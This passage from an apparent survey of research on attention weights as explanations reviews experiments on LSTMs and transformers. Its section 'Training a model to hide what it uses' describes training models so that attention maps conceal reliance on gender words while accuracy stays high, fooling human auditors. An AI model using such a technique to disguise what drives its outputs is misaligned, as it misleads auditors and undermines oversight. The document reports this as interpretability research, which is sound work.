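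In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste". The adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead, but the prediction stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in most of the data sets, the search for adversarial weights found sets almost as different from the originals as possible.

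A text of two words, "great" and "plot", shows how this can happen. Suppose the final layer computes $\theta\cdot c$ with $\theta=(1,-1)$, then applies the function $\sigma$ from the LSTM gates to get a probability of positive sentiment.

| Hidden states | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal: (2, 1) and (1.9, 1.1) | Score 0.98, probability 0.73 | Score 0.82, probability 0.69 |
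| Distinct: (3, 0) and (0, 1) | Score 2.6, probability 0.93 | Score −0.6, probability 0.35 |

If the hidden states for "great" and "plot" are nearly equal, the attention weights hardly affect the prediction. A heatmap that shades "great" would then be misleading, because putting all the weight on "plot" would produce almost the same prediction. If the states are distinct, swapping the two words' weights reverses the prediction.

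To find out which case LSTMs resemble, Mohankumar and colleagues measured the cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. They call the average of these cosines conicity. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 for LSTMs on 14 tasks, and between 0.02 and 0.30 for randomly oriented vectors. On IMDB, it was 0.69 for the LSTM and 0.08 for random vectors.

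A cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the states were less alike than those in the first row of the table. They were still similar enough that shuffling the weights made little difference on several data sets.

The Diabetes data were an exception in Jain and Wallace's experiments. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the record are strong evidence of diabetes. Attention weights can be informative in a recurrent model when the evidence is concentrated in a few places.

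### Removing the states with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights identify important hidden states, not whether they identify important words, so their test doesn't assume that each state stands for its own word.

They removed a state by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others so they summed to one. If three states have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is removed, the others rise to 0.67 and 0.33. They did this in classifiers that predicted the topic of an online question or the rating of a review, with five or ten possible classes. Some classifiers applied attention to all the words at once, while others applied it first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

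In the recurrent models that weighted sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the chosen class. This may be partly because documents are repetitive. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

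Serrano and Smith then removed states in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed, and repeated this with other rankings. A good ranking should change the class after few removals. In every model with an encoder, a ranking based on gradients needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In some recurrent models, the class changed only after almost all the states were removed, so even a correct list of the states that mattered would have been too long to serve as an explanation.

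They ran the same test on three kinds of encoder in the models that weighted words:

- With a recurrent encoder, many states had to go before the decision changed.
- With a convolutional encoder, in which each state depends on at most two neighbouring words on either side, the decision changed much sooner.
- With no encoder, the decision changed sooner still, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

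Serrano and Smith's result supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the encoder without relying on correlations. They conclude that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many states. This makes the weights less reliable even for ranking states by importance, because removing one state leaves copies of its evidence in others. It also explains an observation they cite from earlier work on machine translation, that the attention grid can point to a word next to the right one when a recurrent encoder shifts information between positions.

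Even without an encoder, though, multiplying each weight by its gradient often gave a better ranking than the weight alone. The models without an encoder had more readable weights but were less accurate. On Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from 56.6% with the recurrent encoder to 50.2% with none.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

Alternative weights that a researcher finds by search are weights that the model would never produce itself. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, therefore trained models to produce misleading weights. They chose a set of words that the model should appear to ignore and added a penalty to the training loss:

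$$-\lambda\log(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the total attention weight on those words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 0.69 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $a$ is 0.01.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM classifier was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention weight on words that indicate gender. After training with the penalty on attention to these words, their weight fell below 0.01%, but accuracy was still 96.7%. With the gender words removed from the data, a model reached only 93.3%, so the model trained with the penalty was probably still using them.

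They used a second task to explain how this was possible, identifying a person's gender from a biography in which the pronouns gave the answer. After training with the penalty, they set the remaining attention weight on the pronouns to zero. The LSTM model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information into the states of neighbouring words. The accuracy of a model that applied attention directly to the word vectors fell to about 50%.

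The model without an encoder could use the pronouns despite their low attention weights because it gave them very long vectors. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 adds as much to the average as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Before the remaining weight was set to zero, this model was 99.2% accurate with only 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns. Attention weights can therefore mislead even without mixing between words.

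Pruthi and colleagues also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced the predictions. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights and for none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated explanations 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The sample was small, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

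These experiments show that a developer could use attention weights to mislead an auditor, but not how often the weights are misleading when nobody has trained the model to make them so. The training also did not always work. When the LSTM had to judge film reviews while appearing to attend to an unrelated sentence instead, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

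Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. The component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the connection that made them worth examining. The search for adversarial weights also had a great deal of freedom. For a review of 179 words, the 179 weights must be non-negative but have to satisfy only two equations, one that makes them sum to one and another that keeps the score the same, so it would be surprising if there were no alternatives.

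Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false, since attention might provide one acceptable explanation of a prediction without providing the only one. Several explanations can be acceptable at once if they only have to be plausible, meaning that they give a person a sensible account of the decision. But if an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed, two incompatible explanations are a problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique explanation makes sense under this stricter definition.

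In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention weights can serve as explanations, all on bidirectional LSTMs that classified texts into two classes. In one, they checked whether the model needed attention at all by fixing all the attention weights at the same value, training the model again and comparing F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds.

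| Data set | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On several of these data sets, equal attention weights worked nearly as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news data sets from their later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's case, because 20 Newsgroups had given them their lowest correlations among the classification tasks. It is also a problem for anyone who had used attention heatmaps on such tasks, since a heatmap doesn't show whether the learned weights were needed.

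Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary by training the same model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, they already varied considerably for patients without the diagnosis, so the fact that an adversary could also find very different weights for those patients means less.

They then trained complete adversarial models, which had to produce different weights for every text through a single set of learned parameters. The loss for each text was

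$$\text{distance between the predictions}-\lambda\cdot\text{distance between the weights}$$

One adversarial model trained on IMDB had an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original's, though its attention weights were a distance of 0.405 from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.69. A stronger setting of $\lambda$ raised the distance to 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905. To move their weights equally far, the adversarial models had to change their predictions more than was needed in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, so the earlier method had exaggerated how easily one can manipulate attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter still confirmed Jain and Wallace's basic finding, that different attention weights can give similar predictions, on some data sets.

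The remaining test provided their best evidence in favour of attention. They took the weights from a trained LSTM model and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't help the simpler network. The table gives its F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
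| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDB, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. Anemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the large share of positive cases and to a few indicative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid.

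The LSTM's weights must therefore contain information about individual words, since the simpler network has access to nothing else. This limits how much the encoder can have mixed information between words in these models. But weights that help one network may not faithfully explain another's predictions. The LSTM computes its weights from the whole text, so they could highlight words that fit its decision even if the decision depended on information from many other words. The test is better evidence that attention identifies relevant words than that it shows what caused the prediction.

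### Tasks that need attention more

The dispute concentrated on classifying single texts, where attention is often unnecessary, but translation relies on it more. In Pruthi and colleagues' gated recurrent model for English-to-German translation, fixing the attention weights at equal values reduced the BLEU score from 24.4 to 18.5. Vashishth and colleagues argued in 2019 that findings from text classification may therefore not apply to tasks with two sequences.

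But even when a model needs attention, its weights may not explain a particular word. Pruthi and colleagues reduced the share of attention on the source words corresponding to each translated word from 20.6% to 7.0%, and the BLEU score fell only to 23.7. In their models for simpler tasks, such as copying or reversing a sequence, some of the manipulated attention grids were off by one or two positions, which again suggests that information had moved to neighbouring states. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that a translation model still produced most of the same words when attention was restricted to a single source state. Function words such as "of" and "the" seemed to depend mainly on a general representation of the source sentence.

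### Repairing attention or replacing it

If similar hidden states make the weights uninformative, making the states more different should help. Mohankumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. Their orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. If that mean is (1, 0) and the new state is (3, 1), the model keeps only (0, 1). Their diversity LSTM leaves the cell unchanged and adds a penalty for conicity to the training loss.

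The diversity LSTM reduced conicity on IMDB from 0.69 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Accuracy fell more on the CNN question-answering task, from 63.07% to 58.19%. On several data sets, shuffling the attention weights now changed the predictions substantially, and removing the states with the highest weights first changed the decision after far fewer removals. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. People who compared heatmaps from the two models preferred the diversity LSTM's for 72.3% of Yelp reviews.

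This is stronger evidence about the encoder than a comparison between an LSTM and a much simpler network, because the task, the attention layer and the basic recurrent design stayed the same. But even when the states are distinct, each one may not represent only its own word. The state for "film" could differ from all the others and still contain information about "great". On SNLI, the correlation between attention and gradients fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.51, although the states had become much more distinct.

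Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed this remaining problem by adding a word-level objective to the training of recurrent classifiers. The objective strengthens the connection between each hidden state and the word at its position. They report that their findings make attention more credible as a faithful interpretation. Like the diversity LSTM, this approach requires training a new model, so it can't make an existing model's heatmaps more faithful.

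Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned whether it was worth trying to fix attention as an explanation. They observed that the aim of most such work, often unstated, is to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input saliency methods are designed for that purpose and follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step, when the hidden states may already have mixed information from several words.

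Such methods include gradients, LRP and occlusion. A simple one multiplies the gradient by the input. If the output is $3x_1+x_2$ and the input is (0, 2), the gradients are 3 and 1, but the products are 0 and 2, because the first input contributed nothing to this output. Jain and Wallace had used almost the same quantity to judge attention, and Bastings and Filippova ask why one shouldn't use it directly as the explanation. Convenience is no longer a strong argument for attention either, since common software computes gradients with one line of code and one backward pass.

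Saliency methods are not always a reliable alternative. Two of them, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, failed tests of faithfulness. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method. They acknowledge that some are unreliable, that deleting words can produce texts unlike anything in the training data, and that a list of scores shows little about how words interact. They also think the role of attention inside a network is worth studying in its own right, and allow that heatmaps can help users with other goals.

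Their case against attention is persuasive for developers who want to know which words mattered. It holds even if saliency methods are imperfect, because a method that traces the effect of each word has an advantage over weights that may belong to a mixture of words. But Chaszczewicz still described the wider dispute as ongoing in 2023.

### A flaw whose size depended on the encoder

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced this form of attention for recurrent networks, and the weights were already misleading there, so by the rule adopted earlier this is a flaw. But much of the flaw came from the network beneath the attention layer. Serrano and Smith replaced the encoder, Pruthi and colleagues compared a model with an encoder to one without, and Mohankumar and colleagues altered the hidden states. In each case, the same kind of attention layer became much more informative when its states were less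 mixed or less alike. Some of the problem remained without an encoder, because a small weight on a long vector can still have a large effect.

The method's flaw and its architecture are therefore linked causes of its decline. Recurrent connections were much of the reason attention weights were unreliable explanations, so replacing them could in principle have made the weights more trustworthy, provided the new architecture kept each state closely tied to its own word.

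## Attention weights in transformers

A transformer has no recurrent connections to spread information between words. In its first layer, the vector at each position represents a single token (a word or word fragment) and its place in the text. Each layer then adds a mixture of the other positions' vectors, so a few layers up, each vector also contains information from other tokens. Replacing the LSTM therefore removed recurrent mixing as a reason to distrust attention weights, but the mixing done by attention became a new reason.

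### What one head adds to a position

For position $i$, a single attention head computes a weighted sum over all positions $j$, and the layer adds the result to the vector that was already there:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=x_i+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

With several heads, the layer adds one such sum for each head. The attention map shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The function $f$ multiplies a vector by the head's learned matrices, which can make the vector much longer or shorter, so a position with a high weight may contribute very little. The first term, the residual connection, carries the old vector forward regardless of the weights. From the second layer on, $x_j$ is itself the result of such a sum, so it contains information from positions other than $j$.

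### A calculation with two layers

In this simplified example, a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "the key to the cabinets". Many transformers, including BERT, place an extra token in front of the text, and a classifier uses the final vector at that token's position, the summary position. The example includes only the summary position, "key" and "cabinets". Each layer has one head and no feed-forward network, and $f$ leaves vectors unchanged.

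| Attention from | To summary | To "key" | To "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, summary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "key" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "cabinets" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, summary | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second layer, the summary position gives "cabinets" nine times as much weight as "key". A heatmap of that layer would suggest that the model had picked the wrong noun.

Let $s$, $k$ and $c$ be the three input vectors. After the first layer, the positions hold $2s$, $2k$ and $0.8k+1.2c$. The second layer then gives the summary position

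$$2s+0.1\,(2k)+0.9\,(0.8k+1.2c)=2s+0.92k+1.08c$$

The two nouns contribute almost equally. The attention map correctly shows that the summary position got most of its new information from the "cabinets" position, but by then much of the information at the "cabinets" position had come from "key".

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this calculation into a method that needs only the attention weights. They average the heads in each layer to get one matrix $A$, give the residual connection half of the total weight, and multiply the layers together:

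$$\hat A_l=0.5\,A_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\,\hat A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each position keeping its own vector. In the example, the summary row of $\hat A_2$ is (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), and multiplying it by $\hat A_1$ gives (0.5, 0.23, 0.27). These are the coefficients 2, 0.92 and 1.08 divided by 4, so rollout is exact for this simplified network. The multiplication adds up every path from an input to the output, a sum that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out for one token. Without the residual term, the result would be 0.82 for "key" and 0.18 for "cabinets", so it depends heavily on assuming an equal split.

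Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The model was 96% accurate. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these scores and the attention from the summary position.

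| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of that layer | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Unprocessed weights work best in the first layer, where the vectors are still unmixed, and hardly work at all in the second. In higher layers, the weights are almost uniform. Rollout improves with depth and by the last layer works far better than the unprocessed weights. In the first layer, the rows differ only in the residual term, which lowers the correlation because it gives at least half the weight to the summary position itself.

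The advantage was much smaller on other measures. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the last layer with gradients instead, the correlation rose only from 0.46 for unprocessed weights to 0.54 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they used to classify film reviews, both correlations were weak, at 0.09 and 0.13. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the output. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

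*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for comparing rollout only with the unprocessed weights. It proposes combining attention with relevance scores and gradients to get a separate heatmap for each class. Rollout can't do this because its formula has no term for the class. It gives the same numbers whether the goal is to explain why a model preferred "is" to "are" or "are" to "is". Similarly, deconvolution gave nearly the same picture for any class.

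Rollout also needs adjusting for most current language models. Abnar and Zuidema developed it on an encoder, where every position can attend to every other. In a model that generates text, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens accumulate weight simply because all later tokens can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using the method.

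Text generation adds another chain of influence, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) applies a similar idea to that chain. Suppose the last word of an answer gets 0.2 of its influence directly from prompt word A and 0.8 from an earlier word in the answer, which got half its influence from A and half from prompt word B. In total, A contributes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and B contributes 0.4, whereas a method that counts only direct influence would leave B out. Walker and Ewetz cite rollout as a precedent for making the influences on each token sum to one, but their method accepts scores from any attribution technique. They describe it as an abstraction for tracing influence and do not claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

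### High weights on short vectors

Rollout corrects for mixing between positions but still treats every weight as an amount of information. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for the other omission. They multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, and measure a position's contribution as

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|$$

In one head of BERT's smaller version, the transformed vectors ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66. There, as in the recurrent classifiers, a small weight on a long vector can outweigh a large weight on a short one. This head was extreme, and lengths typically stayed within about 22% of the average.

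The correction matters most for tokens that carry little meaning. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the marker separating two passages in its input, but changing those weights made little difference to its predictions. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a head attends to this separator when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. Attention weights must sum to one, so the head can't give every token zero weight.

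Kobayashi and colleagues supported this explanation with 992 passages from Wikipedia. For the separator, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was high. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. They also found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that the attention weights barely show. An attention map can therefore make punctuation and markers look important when they contribute almost nothing.

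An attention sink is a position that attracts weight regardless of its meaning. In models that generate text, the first few tokens are often sinks. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found one while measuring how attention declines with distance. In one of their models, average attention fell by about 87% between 5 and 95 tokens back. At 100 tokens back, it was more than three and a half times the level at 5, because their sampling had landed on the beginning of the text, so they had to exclude that distance from the analysis. Rollout does not correct for sinks, since it multiplies their weights through the layers like any others.

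The length correction also improved word alignment, which Bahdanau and colleagues had first recommended attention grids for. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with the largest value. The table gives the error rate in the best layer.

| Matched with | Attention weights | Weights times vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| The word the model is about to write | 47.7 | 41.4 |
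| The word the model has just written | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Accounting for vector length helped in both cases, but matching the grid to the right English word helped more. In its early layers, the model attends to the source word that matches the English word it has just received, so reading the grid as if it concerned the next English word shifts the alignments by one place. With both corrections, the error rate was below the 28.4 of fast_align, an established alignment program, but above the 21.0 of another.

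This correction can still mislead, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel when the head adds them. The correction also covers only one layer at a time. To trace an output to its inputs, a researcher needs to consider the mixing, the lengths and the feed-forward networks together, and attention is a small part of that fuller account.

### Ranking words and describing a step

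These problems affect two uses of attention maps differently. In the older use, researchers rank input words by attention and claim that the highest-ranked words mattered most to the output, as in the 2019 dispute that began with Jain and Wallace. They have to show that keeping or removing those words affects the output more than keeping or removing other words.

The newer use of attention weights is to describe one step inside a mechanism, for example that a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Such a description doesn't imply that the token was important overall, so it needs different evidence. A researcher has to show what the head responds to and what it passes on, then intervene on one of these to check that the output changes as the description predicts. The mixing of information across positions doesn't undermine the description, because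 the description can include it.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism of this kind. Suppose a story contains the name "Zane Quill" and later "Zane" again. Two heads in different layers can predict that "Quill" comes next:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at "Quill" attends to the token before it and copies in the information that this token was "Zane".
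2. In the later layer, a head at the second "Zane" searches for a position that follows an earlier "Zane". It finds "Quill" and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

The second of these, the induction head, can find "Quill" only because the vector at that position already contains information about the neighbouring word. This mixing makes a ranking of words by attention weight unreliable, but the induction head depends on it. A transformer with only one layer can't form an induction head because the mixing has to happen in an earlier layer.

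Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by two properties, which they test on a repeated sequence of random tokens so that the model can't be completing phrases memorized in training. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that following token more likely. Only the first property is visible in an attention map.

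"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, defined as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones. The researchers examined 34 transformers during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

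Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models, they call it correlational, since something else that develops at the same time could be responsible for in-context learning. One can accept that induction heads exist and copy sequences in large models while doubting that they explain most in-context learning. Research on how induction heads develop has continued, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they take longer to appear when the context is longer.

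### Why a head attends where it does

The induction work described what certain heads attend to. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to explain why. Anthropic's earlier diagrams of a model's computation had treated the attention patterns as given. When the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the diagram showed that "Sally" in the first sentence led to the answer, but not why the model had attended to that word.

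A head computes an attention score by comparing the vector at the position that is looking (the query side) with the vector at the position it might attend to (the key side). Sparse autoencoders can write each vector as a sum of learned features. If the query side has features $u_i$ with activations $a_i$ and the key side has features $v_j$ with activations $b_j$, then

$$\text{score}=x_q^{\top}Wx_k\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top}Wv_j\big)$$

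where $W$ comes from the head's weights. The full version adds terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Every term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs in order of size.

In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of pair stood out when the model reached the second "Mary". One matched "Mary" with "token after Mary", and the other matched "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. To use invented numbers, if the first pair had activations of 2 and 3 and an interaction of 1, and the second had activations of 1 and 2 and an interaction of 0.5, the score would be 2 × 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 7, with 1 coming from the second pair.

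Kamath and colleagues then tested such explanations by intervening on the model. In the original prompt, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only where a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads computed their scores. They left the word itself and the rest of the network's access to it unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

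The experiment needed so many heads partly because other heads compensate. When some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to. When the attention patterns of all the other heads were held fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. Removing a single head can therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it, so a negative result from such a test is hard to interpret.

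In another case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow and answered yes. The researchers found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer to no. The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

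This is much better evidence than a heatmap, but it covers a handful of prompts in one model. The method explains the score for one position, but the final weight also depends on the scores for every other position. Finding out why a head gave a competing position little weight still takes manual inspection. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer back to features for "correct answer" but couldn't work out how the model had computed those features.

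Several groups are trying to explain attention patterns. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the joint query-key space into interpretable parts, but describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

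### Attention against random words

Others still use attention to rank words, and a 2026 evaluation shows how well this works on language models that generate text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

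$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty text})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a review scores 0.78 in full, 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 when no tokens remain, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so a random ranking would have a win rate of about 50%.

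Deleting most of a text leaves an input unlike what the model normally reads. Basu and Chakraborty therefore ran a second version, which fills the gaps with tokens from other examples. The table gives attention's win rates with deletion first and filling second.

| Model | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | IMDB (whole film reviews) | e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | AG News (topics) |
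|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
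| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

With deletion, attention's win rates range from 44.0% to 94.9%, and 16 of the 28 are above 60%, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty use for faithfulness. Attention often identifies useful words, but nobody could have predicted from the architecture alone where it would. On the same IMDB texts, one model scores near the top of the scale and another scores below chance.

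Basu and Chakraborty also tested a gradient method. Of the 56 deletion results for the two methods, 18 were worse than chance, 4 from attention and 14 from gradients. Attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 direct comparisons. In some film reviews, the gradient method ranked the word "a" above every adjective. These results count against the advice to replace attention with saliency methods, although they cover only one such method. Integrated gradients needed too much memory for the larger models, but with BERT on SST-2, both it and LIME did better than attention.

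The choice of test can change whether attention appears to do better than random selection. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beats 86.4% of random sets with deletion but only 42.6% with filling. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. On SST-2, GPT-2's win rate for attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% over five prompts. In the same experiments, GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI questions correctly, which is about chance for questions with three possible answers, so some of the scores are for explanations of what were probably guesses.

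Basu and Chakraborty averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads. That average combines heads that collect content with heads that may be attending mostly to an attention sink. It also ignores how layers mix information across tokens and the lengths of the vectors being weighted. Their results show how the simplest way of reading attention weights performs, and a corrected version might do better.

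### Moving attention on purpose

Dangal and Shakya tested attention by changing it. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays that keep earlier context available. If so, a model that attends to them more should make better use of that context. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every such token, in all layers and heads:

$$\alpha_{ij}\propto\exp\big(\text{score}_{ij}+\delta\big)\quad\text{if token } j \text{ is one of these}$$

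With $\delta=2$, such a token's weight relative to a token without the bonus rises by a factor of about 7.4. The measured effect was much smaller because many tokens received the same bonus and the weights must sum to one. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases, so the share of total attention that shifted may be small.

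The predicted improvement mostly did not occur. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention reflects a computation but does not cause it, and that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors.

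Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the missing improvements that matter most are at 40 to 90 tokens. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define only as the decline of attention with distance, so it is unclear how far the figures measure the model's predictions.

A second experiment tested whether models whose attention declines faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four invented names, and the model had to rank the right one above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B, which succeeded in 84.0% of trials, and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which succeeded in 58.5%. The model that kept more attention therefore did better, although Dangal and Shakya present this as the opposite of what the decline in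 attention would predict. OPT-1.3B's results at different distances give them better support. It succeeded in 36.0% of trials at 10 tokens and 84.0% at 80, although its attention was much lower at 80. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

Dangal and Shakya pushed every head in the same direction and saw little change, while Kamath and colleagues altered particular features in selected heads and reversed the model's answer. Both results are possible if the answer depends on which head attends and what it collects, and if an average over all heads hides this.

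### A dominant component and a weaker reading

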